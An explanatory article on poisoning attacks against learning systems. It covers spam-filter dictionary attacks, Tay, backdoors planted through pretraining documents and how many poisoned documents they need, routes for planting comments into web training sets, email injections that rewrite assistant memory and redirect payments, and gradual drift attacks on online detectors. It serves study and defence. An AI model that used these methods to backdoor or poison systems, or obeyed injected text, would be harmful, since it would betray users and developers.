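# How untrusted inputs can change learning systems, and whether trust labels and approval gates prevent it

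## How outside signals change a learning system

Poisoning is an attack on computer systems that learn or keep a memory. The attacker changes the system to their advantage without breaking in, by writing something it will take in anyway, such as a web page, an email or a product rating. Spam filters were early targets because they learn from mail that spammers send. Language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what text comes next, have the same weakness on a larger scale. So do agents, which combine a language model with software that can search, send email and keep notes.

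There are two main defenses. One is to sort sources into trust classes, label each piece of information by class, and use the label to limit what the information may influence. The other is an approval gate, where a rule, a test, a second model or a person accepts or rejects each change before it takes effect. How well either works depends on what is changing and who had the right to change it.

### A supplier changes banks

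Suppose an AI agent reads a company's email and prepares its payments. Its notes include the bank account number of a supplier that the company pays every month. An email arrives in the supplier's name, saying that the firm has changed banks and giving a new account number. Both real suppliers and fraudsters send such emails, and the two can be identical except for the account number, so careful reading won't distinguish them. The company has to verify the change another way, for instance by calling the supplier on a phone number it already had.

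Business email compromise is a type of fraud that is older than AI assistants. The attacker typically impersonates an executive or a trusted vendor, according to Enterprise Security Tech, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts reported losses at 3 billion dollars for 2025. If an employee uses an AI assistant that reads email, the attacker can try to deceive the assistant as well. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) covers a conference session in which Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, used hidden text in an email to steer Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In one of Bargury's videos, according to Futurism, Copilot changed the recipient of a bank transfer because of an email that the employee did not have to open.

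### State, signals and updates

Whatever a system carries from one use to the next is its *persistent state*, S. A *signal* is any input that can contribute to a change in S, and an *update* is the change itself:

$$S' = U(S, x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

The x's are signals, U is the update rule and S′ is the state after the update. The attacker chooses some of the signals but cannot edit S or rewrite U. This excludes intruders who alter a model directly, who are a problem for ordinary computer security. MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, also covers them in its entry *Poison AI Model*. An *untrusted source* is one whose author has no authority to change the system, so the supplier is untrusted in this sense even when perfectly honest.

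U is easiest to see in a classifier, a program that sorts things into classes such as spam and not spam, when it learns from one example at a time. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, write the rule as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\big(\nabla \ell(w_t,(x_t,y_t)) + \nabla\Omega(w_t)\big)$$

The weights w are the numbers that determine the classifier's behaviour. Each example consists of features x and a label y, the supposed right answer. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the current weights are on that example. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the rule moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and Ω is a penalty on large weights that does not depend on the data. An attacker can influence this formula only through the pair (x, y), but the next step starts from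 w_{t+1}, so one altered example affects every later set of weights.

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the whole data stream, the algorithm and any defences, but may alter at most K examples. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with memory and assumes an attacker who knows much less. This attacker does not know which model the agent runs on, cannot see or edit its memory and cannot pose as its user. The attacker can only plant text where the agent will read it. Both attackers fit the model above, because that model limits what an attacker controls but not what an attacker knows.

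*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divides U into steps that generate candidate changes, select one, and commit it to the state. A candidate that has no effect until something accepts it is a *proposal*, and the gate is the check between proposal and commitment. Dash and colleagues report that agents typically have no check between deciding to remember something and storing it.

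### Four kinds of state

A language model has the same kind of *weights* as the classifier, but far more of them. *Pretraining* sets them by making the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, largely from the open web. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples suited to a particular job. Anyone who can get a document into either collection supplies a signal. A *backdoor*, learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, is hard to find because nobody can simply read what a model has learned from its weights. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* gives this difficulty as a reason attackers tamper with training data.

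*Rating-trained behaviour* is also stored in the weights, but an attacker influences it through ratings instead of text. *Learning from ratings* makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer people rated highly, often using a second model trained to predict the ratings. Suppose the office staff give the assistant a thumbs-up whenever it updates payment details promptly and a thumbs-down whenever it stops to ask. Training on those ratings would make it less likely to ask.

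*Memory* is text stored outside the model. The *runtime*, the ordinary software around the model, saves entries and later fetches the relevant ones into the context window, which is the text the model processes at once. The weights don't change. The supplier's new account number would most likely end up in memory, through an explicit command to remember it or an automatic summary of the day's mail.

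*Skills and standing instructions* are also stored text, but they describe what the agent should do. A skill is a saved procedure that the agent loads when a task seems to match it, while a standing instruction is included in every conversation. After handling the supplier's email, an agent might save a skill for updating the record and paying whenever a supplier sends new bank details. That skill would put every supplier's money at risk, whereas a wrong account number in memory misdirects only one supplier's. Dash and colleagues likewise rate stored procedures as the higher-impact target, because these procedures directly govern execution.

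### Prompt injection and poisoning

A *prompt injection* is text in the material a model is reading, which the model follows as if its user or operator had written it. Bargury's email to Copilot was one. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with no structural boundary between instructions and data.

If a system's behaviour is written as F(S, x), a function of its state S and its present input x, an injection acts through x and poisoning acts through S. Removing an injected email returns the behaviour to what it was, so the attacker needs the text to be present every time. Once a poisoned update has changed the state to S′, F(S′, x) differs from F(S, x) even for inputs the attacker never touched, and deleting the original email does not undo the change. For memory, one successful write is enough,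 as Dash and colleagues point out. The two can be told apart by removing the suspect text, starting a fresh session and checking whether the odd behaviour is still there.

An injection can cause poisoning if it tells the model to store something. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records a demonstration in which researchers sent an email with visually hidden text to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. The text led ChatGPT to create or alter its own memories, which directed it to keep sensitive information and carry out the attacker's actions in later conversations. Those conversations no longer needed the email, because the memories returned to the context window as the assistant's own stored information. Microsoft also describes companies that, for marketing, embed prompts meant to influence what assistants remember and which sources they recommend, with results that vary by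 platform.

MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* groups planted memories with messages planted in a conversation thread. The two are better treated separately when studying lasting change, because starting a new thread can clear the messages, while the memories can carry over.

Poisoning does not require an injection either. The supplier's email contains no instructions to the assistant, only a claim that may be false. The assistant files the claim because its job is to record facts about suppliers. A detector that looks for hidden instructions would not flag the email.

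### What makes a change unauthorised

An *unauthorised change* is an update that was neither requested nor approved by anyone entitled to make it, even if the new information is true. Suppose the assistant stores the new account number by itself, and the supplier really has moved banks. The payment arrives, but the change was still unauthorised. Now suppose the finance manager believes a fraudster's email and approves the new number. The company loses its money through an authorised update. A rule that the manager must approve every change of account would have stopped the first update but not the second, which the manager could have caught by phoning the supplier.

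It seems sensible to treat switching on the assistant's memory as permission to keep notes, but not as consent to add a new payee at a stranger's request. If it counted as approval of everything the assistant later stored, no entry could ever be unauthorised, and the term would be useless. By the same reasoning, a developer who orders a training run on web pages has not approved a backdoor that someone left in them. Some cases will be borderline, though not those involving payments.

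An unauthorised change does not require an attacker either. Gong and colleagues describe how an agent can summarise a strategy that worked but leave out the conditions that made it safe. For example, the manager might once have approved a change of account after phoning the supplier, and the assistant might remember only that this supplier's changes are fine.

### Malicious errors, spam filters and Tay

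In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples, and a year later he extended it to examples that contain errors. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which first appeared in 1988, Kearns and Li worked out how much error a learner can tolerate. In their setting, each example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows both the right answer and the current internal state of the learning algorithm. Valiant had suspected that learning is feasible only at very low error rates, and some of their results support this. The adversary's share of the examples essentially sets a minimum error rate for any learner. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still uses this limit as background.

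Spam filters turned the adversary into a real person with something to sell. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Spammers had long practised evasion, rewording their mail until a fixed filter let it through. Nelson and colleagues changed the filter. SpamBayes gives each word w a raw score

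$$P_S(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

where s_w is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain w, and h_w is the same share for the legitimate messages. Take a word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0. Now the attacker sends 101 messages that each contain an entire English dictionary, and the filter trains on them as spam. The word now occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score jumps to about 0.83. Thousands of other uncommon words go the same way, and they drag ordinary mail with them.

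In the experiments, dictionary emails making up about 1% of the training messages were enough to make the filter useless to most people. That percentage makes the attack look a little smaller than it was, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, because at 2% of the messages the dictionary emails held about seven times as many tokens as all the original mail together. A second, less conspicuous attack is closer to the supplier's case. A contractor who wants to hide a competitor's bid sends the victim spam full of the competitor's company, product and staff names, so that the filter learns to treat those names as signs of spam. With 300 such emails and only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 target messages.

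The emails in these attacks were correctly labelled as spam, and the filter's owner wanted it to learn from spam. But the owner had not asked for a filter that hides a competitor's bid. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) later asked more generally how to tell whether a learning system is secure.

The best-known public case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Microsoft released Tay, which was supposed to learn from conversation, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It took Tay offline about 16 hours later, after the chatbot had posted a stream of racist and otherwise offensive messages. The usual explanation is that users taught Tay to post them. The MITRE ATLAS entry on Tay, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, classifies the case as poisoning and attributes it to users who exploited a feedback loop and skewed Tay's training data.

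Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day from posts on Twitter and the message board 4chan for the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users began baiting Tay in the morning, but by Thomas's account they did not poison it in those first hours. At about 16:50 one user discovered that Tay would echo any text that followed "repeat after me", and instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later. Thomas first wrote that the dictated phrases had become part of Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the claim after finding no sign that Tay used them again. Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), went through tens of thousands of tweets and attributed almost all the objectionable ones to dictation.

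Users dictated almost all of the offensive tweets by Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but not every one. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered, without dictation, that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". One account in the AI Incident Database takes this as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. Thomas thinks the program garbled the sentence by recombining a large body of text, which could happen without any trolls. He had no access to Tay's code, and the tweet alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. If trolls influenced Tay only by dictating tweets, they changed its output but never its state. Showing that they poisoned it would require logs in which a phrase from one user turned up later, unprompted, in a conversation with another.

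Thomas quotes a developer who had logs for a much more modest chatbot. It began producing racist language a day or two after launch, and the developer traced the language to a single vitriolic user. Months later the chatbot was much improved, but it still occasionally made a racist remark.

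## Planted documents in training data

Someone who plants a document for pretraining can't see its effect within seconds, as Tay's users could with their messages. The attacker controls only the text and where it appears. A crawler has to copy the page, a developer has to keep the copy and train on it, and the model then goes through further training before the public can use it.

### From a web page to a training set

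An attacker can publish on a website of their own or add text to other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, which automated software can fill in on thousands of sites. They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches a training set as a product:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{captured})$$

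Graf and colleagues checked 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies text for many language models, and found that 3.4% were injectable, meaning they had a place for comments.

Next, the crawler has to save the comment. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running scripts. It usually captures comments, but it misses advertisements because a script fetches them later. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots, so buying ads would be a poor way to poison a model. An extraction program then strips out menus and other clutter. To avoid spamming real sites, the researchers replaced existing comments in saved pages with their own, about 38 words each, and 71.9% of these remained after extraction.

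Developers discard most of what they extract. Graf and colleagues applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set. Of the comment pages, 28.8% passed rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses, 40.4% of those passed a test for English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality classifier, which left 5.5% of the original pages. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the rest of the page. The researchers also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds to get them past the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

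Multiplying 0.034 by 0.719 and 0.055 gives about 0.0013, or 0.13%. Whether that is a lot depends on how many documents an attacker needs.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured this for a simple backdoor. The study was by the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Earlier experiments usually gave the attacker a percentage of the training data, up to 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison, which Souly and colleagues considered unrealistic. They instead fixed the number of poisoned documents.

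They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which makes good use of a given computing budget. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

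The backdoor made a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could test for it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant.

They scored the output by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. For a text of T tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

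where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token had a one-in-k chance, the perplexity is k. The models continued 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text and was no harder to poison.

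Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have offset the greater dilution of the poison in their training data. The additional runs suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because quadrupling the clean text at a fixed model size made little difference. A test on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, is further evidence of this. Four batches of poisoned data installed a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, whether they came a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or at the end. In fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. All of these are simple behaviours, and Anthropic's summary of the study limits the main result to simple, low-stakes backdoors.

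At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, getting 250 documents to survive would take about 190,000 attempts (250 divided by 0.0013). That counts an attempt on every page, including the 96.6% with no detected comments. Someone who tried only the pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts. But only 23% of the comment pages in the researchers' platform breakdown let visitors post without an account, and the estimate leaves out any spam protection that doesn't show in the saved page.

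The calculation also combines two different kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments had 38 words. Neither study shows that 250 short comments would install a backdoor. Gibberish may also be less likely than a fluent comment to reach the training data, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

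### Why a rare trigger needs few examples

The size of each step in the classifier's update rule does not depend on the number of other examples in the training set. Pretraining works similarly, though it averages the steps for a batch of documents. More clean text therefore weakens a backdoor only if training on it undoes some of the weight changes that the planted documents caused. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so a model can keep the planted association without predicting clean text any worse. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes similarly exploited the fact that few legitimate messages contained the uncommon words whose scores it raised.

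Some of Souly and colleagues' side experiments fit this account. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold, which lengthens each step, cut the poisoned examples needed to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20. Packing many poisoned documents into the same batch made each less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data, but leave the question open.

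Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a much simpler case exactly. Their classifier is a single artificial neuron:

$$f(x) = w^{\top}x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^{\top}x)^2 + c$$

The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and flips the labels of those examples. If β is zero, the classifier is linear and can respond to the trigger only by tilting its existing boundary, so the attacker needs a strength proportional to π^(−1/2). If the neuron can also learn a feature, u lines up with the trigger, the squared term becomes a dedicated trigger detector, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). If π is reduced by a factor of 100, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against the feature learner. In both cases accuracy on clean inputs stays the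 same to first order in π, so an ordinary accuracy test would give little warning.

Dilution therefore makes the attack only slightly harder. Under the theory, if the clean data grows twentyfold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the attacker needs a trigger about twice as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the same trigger throughout. One possible reason for the gap is that the theory assumes a neuron at the exact minimum of its loss, where clean and poisoned data are in balance, while pretraining stops well short of any such balance.

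### What survives later training

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining before releasing it as an assistant. Instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on example conversations, teaches it to answer requests. Many developers then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, for instance by direct preference optimization (DPO), and use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task.

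Once the German-switching backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues first continued pretraining Pythia on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly. In a related run, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. Tuning on examples that answered German questions in English worked much faster. It brought the success rate down to almost nothing in Pythia, and 100 examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those examples trained directly against the behaviour the backdoor produced, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples that way.

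In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a backdoor that made models output gibberish survived alignment tuning, the training meant to make a model helpful and harmless, even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments could make a model favour one company over a rival, an effect that needs no trigger. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with comments that favoured one company, such as Citroën over Renault. Then they checked which of two completions each model assigned a higher probability. The completions were identical except that the company names were swapped. The table shows the shift towards the favoured company, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

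| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the higher rate, every pretrained model shifted by about 20 points. After clean instruction tuning, 40% of that shift remained in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. The test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, so the remaining shift in the two largest models could be noise.

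Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a backdoor that made an agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing on the user's computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned each model into an agent through clean instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a kind of text that can occur naturally in a user's request, the smallest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. When the trigger was a rare string, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Counting any success in 32 attempts makes the rates look high, since an 8% chance per attempt is enough to give 93%, but a widely used agent would give the attacker far more than 32 attempts.

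A dose of 0.1% is 100 million tokens here, which is a lot to plant. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, Hu and colleagues' largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, measured in a single training run. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor needed a tenth as many documents, but it did not have to survive tuning. Hu and colleagues' largest model was also smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' 2025 study. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger than theirs, to be at least as vulnerable, but they have not tested any.

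Much of this evidence fits the rule that tuning removes a planted behaviour when it trains the model to do the opposite. For example, tuning on German questions with English answers removed the language switch. The rule would also explain why, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO deactivated a backdoor that had worked more than 90% of the time after instruction tuning. That backdoor produced harmful answers, which preference tuning typically discourages. There was no reason for Hu and colleagues' clean tuning data to include their trigger, so nothing in it contradicted the planted behaviour.

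This explanation fits the fading company preference less well, because chat and safety examples are unlikely to compare Citroën with Renault. Perhaps tuning teaches models to be neutral about products in general, and larger models apply that neutrality to more cases, but Graf and colleagues did not test this.

### Number or proportion

Adding clean training data defends against poisoning if the attack depends on the proportion of poisoned examples, but not if it depends on their number, because the attacker then needs no more of them as the training set grows. Souly and colleagues found that the number matters. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found the same across 161 fine-tuning runs, in which fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed a backdoor, whatever their share of the data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which used fine-tuning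 data to plant covert preferences, found instead that the proportion matters, since 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 were as potent as 4,000 out of 10,000.

The two findings are compatible if what counts is the proportion among the examples that bear on the planted behaviour:

$$\rho = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

Here n is the number of poisoned examples and m is the number of clean ones that train the same behaviour in the opposite direction. For a trigger that never occurs in clean text, m is zero and ρ is 1 however large the training set grows, so the attack depends only on whether n is large enough for the model to learn the association. For a covert preference, m is above zero. Draganov and colleagues' poisoned examples looked like ordinary short answers with a slight bias, and every clean short answer trains the model towards having no bias. Doubling the number of both poisoned and clean examples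 leaves ρ unchanged.

On this account, a planted preference should depend on the amount of poison rather than its proportion if clean text rarely touches on the subject. That is probably true of the claim that Renault is better than Citroën for rural driving, so Graf and colleagues' pretrained models allow a rough check. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model got about 260,000 tokens of poison at a rate of 0.01%, and the 709-million-parameter model got about 284,000 at 0.001%. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those rates, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. When both models had the same 0.01% rate, the shifts were 9.5 and 17.6 points. So before tuning, the amount of poison predicts the shift better than its proportion does, though the models' different sizes may also affect the comparison.

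An attacker who only wants to make a model worse at everything has the hardest job, because every clean sentence pulls the other way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage as the relative rise Δ in perplexity on clean text and found that it roughly follows the poison rate ε:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Standard smooth theory predicts a = 2, meaning that halving the poison rate would quarter the damage. This is because a small disturbance has no first-order effect at the best point for clean data. Halder and colleagues measured non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time. In their theory, such exponents can arise when rare examples carry much of the useful information. Their experiments used larger poison fractions than backdoor studies do and contained no backdoor, so the power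 law doesn't conflict with a threshold of 250 documents.

### Attempts to seed the web

People already publish text for AI systems to pick up, but reports about it often confuse training with live search. Many chatbots search the web and put the results into the context window, so a search result is part of the input x. A training document changes the state S. Blocking a website removes its pages from the search results but doesn't undo any change they made to S during training.

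Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who made up a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put it on a personal website. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. That is much too fast for pretraining, so live search is a better explanation than the training data poisoning in Schneier's title.

The best-documented campaign is that of Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation, found that chatbots reproduced Pravda's narratives in 33% of their responses (reported in Meduza, 2025). NewsGuard described this as infiltration of "retrieved data", so the figure doesn't establish whether the narratives entered training data. In 2025, UTS, an Australian university, published an article on whether Russia was succeeding or the alarm was a moral panic.

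For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, counted the English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a source of training data. It found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl holds roughly 2 billion items. To test what a model had memorized, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before instruction tuning, the first sentence of a known article and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine that the Russian state outlet RT published in January 2023. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times.

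Common Crawl also had nearly 10,000 pages from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model could not reproduce any of the text that DFRLab tried. The websites of Glassbridge, a Chinese network, loaded their articles by script, so Common Crawl had mostly saved pages without the article text. The test can miss text that a model learned from but can't recite, and a model that recites an article's next lines won't necessarily assert the article's claims when a user asks. DFRLab's claim that only a full retraining can fix a poisoned model is too strong, given the tuning experiments.

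Some campaigns are meant to damage the models themselves. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to feed corrupted training data to crawlers. Its members reportedly work for major US AI companies. The article presents serious harm to the industry only as a theoretical possibility if the project grew large enough.

The Llama model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of Pravda's pages existed. The decisive test would be to run the same completions on a large, openly available base model with a later cutoff, then ask its tuned version about the same events with search switched off. This would show whether the 40,000 pages had any effect, but it was not yet possible when DFRLab wrote.

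## Gradual manipulation of systems that learn continuously

Unlike a language model in pretraining, many smaller systems learn from data as it arrives because what they model keeps changing. For example, an intrusion detector must adapt as a website's normal traffic changes from month to month. Continuous learning lets an attacker see the effect of each submission and choose the next one accordingly. It also weakens checks on individual items, since every item can pass while the total change keeps growing.

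### A detector that follows its data

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked this out for one of the simplest learning systems. The detector turns each web request into a point and keeps a running mean c of the points it has accepted. It accepts a new point x if x lies within a radius r of c, and otherwise raises an alarm. After accepting a point, it moves the mean:

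$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

With n = 100, each new point has a weight of 0.01. Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies 4r from the centre. They first submit a harmless point on the boundary, in the direction of the malicious one. The detector accepts it, and the centre moves by 0.01r. The boundary moves too, so the next harmless point can lie 0.01r further out. After 300 points the centre has moved 3r, and the malicious request is on the boundary, where the detector accepts it.

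Now suppose the detector gives its whole history equal weight and starts from 100 honest points. The first attack point has a weight of 1/101, the second 1/102, and so on, so each moves the centre a little less than the one before. Kloft and Laskov's bound on the distance moved after i attack points, measured in radii, is

$$D_i \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Setting D to 3 gives 100(e³ − 1), or about 1,900 points. But legitimate points lose weight in the same way, so this detector also becomes slower to follow real changes in traffic. A detector that forgets old data can keep adapting, but an attacker needs fewer points to shift it.

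Choosing carefully which point to drop doesn't slow the attacker much. Dropping the oldest point or a random one lets the attacker progress at about the same rate. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the centre still moved at a steady rate when the point nearest to the new arrival was dropped, even though this keeps the remaining points varied. It moved faster when the data had more dimensions.

### Honest traffic as a brake

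The 300-point attack assumes that the attacker sends all the traffic. If honest users send some of it, their points pull the centre back. When the centre is D radii from where it started, an attack point pushes it outwards by r/n, while an honest point pulls it back by Dr/n on average. If the attacker sends a share ν of the points, the two effects balance at

$$D_{\max} = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker must therefore control 75% of the traffic to move the centre by 3r, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% can expect to move it by only about 0.05r.

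0.05r is nearly enough for some real attacks. Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute, and generated 20 kinds of attack with Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing. These attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so by the formula an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of one attack that should have needed 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. That much traffic could be expensive to send to a busy site, but on a site with 850 ordinary requests a day, the attacker would need to send only about 150 more.

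The formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points. Once the centre has moved far enough, some of them fall outside the boundary, the detector stops learning from them, and they slow the attack less. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that if false alarms exceed a set rate, the operator restores a safe earlier state and switches learning off for a while. To measure that rate reliably, the operator can hold new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it. The rule would stop the 300-point attack long before the end, because a centre that has moved 3r leaves every honest point outside the boundary. It is less useful against an attack that needs to move the centre less than a fifth of a radius, because so small a shift may cause very few false alarms.

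### Planning an attack over many updates

Against this detector the attacker can't do better than to submit a boundary point every time. Other learners reward planning. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle. The *state* is the current model θ together with the next honest data point z. The *action* is the altered point a that the attacker passes to the learner instead. Each step has a *cost*:

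$$g(\theta_t, z_t, a_t) = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)$$

The first term measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, the second measures how much the attacker changed the data, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacker tries to minimise the total of this sum over time, with later steps counting slightly less. The attacker doesn't know the future honest data, so it guesses them from past data, plans a fixed number of steps ahead (the *horizon*), carries out only the first step, then plans again.

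In one test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers, and the attacker tried to move its estimates from the true centres, −1 and +1, to −3 and +3. The attacker's aim was to minimise a penalty, which totalled 3,643 over 500 steps if it did nothing. A greedy attacker, which considered only the current step, reduced this to 3,372. Planning 100 steps ahead reduced it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew all the future data. The greedy attacker made only slight changes, because the immediate benefit of a larger one never outweighed its added penalty. The planner made large changes early, then small ones to hold the model in place.

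A planned attack of this kind might be easiest to notice at the start. But the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work can alter every data point and see the model after each step, while someone who only sends requests to a website can do far less.

The best timing also depends on when the attacker needs the result. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two settings. In the *semi-online* setting, only the final classifier matters, so the attacker maximises the damage at the last step, f(w_T). In the *fully-online* setting, the system also uses every intermediate classifier, so the attacker maximises the sum of f(w_t) over all steps. In their experiments on streams of 400 examples, the semi-online setting was easier to attack. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the most effective semi-online attacks altered examples near the end of the stream.

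Learners whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable, and attacks on them concentrated on the beginning. Falling weights protect a learner only if its early data are clean. They protected the detector in the running-mean example, where the attacker arrived after 100 honest points. If the detector had seen only 10 honest points first, about 200 attack points would move an equally weighted mean by 3r, fewer than the 300 needed against the detector that forgets. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using an average of recent classifiers, so that no small group of examples has too much influence, but they did not test this.

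### Poison in a new task can damage old ones

In *continual learning*, a neural network learns tasks in sequence, often without keeping the data from earlier ones. New training tends to overwrite what the network learned earlier, and an attacker can make this worse. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks by someone who controls the data for a single task and cannot see the model or any other task.

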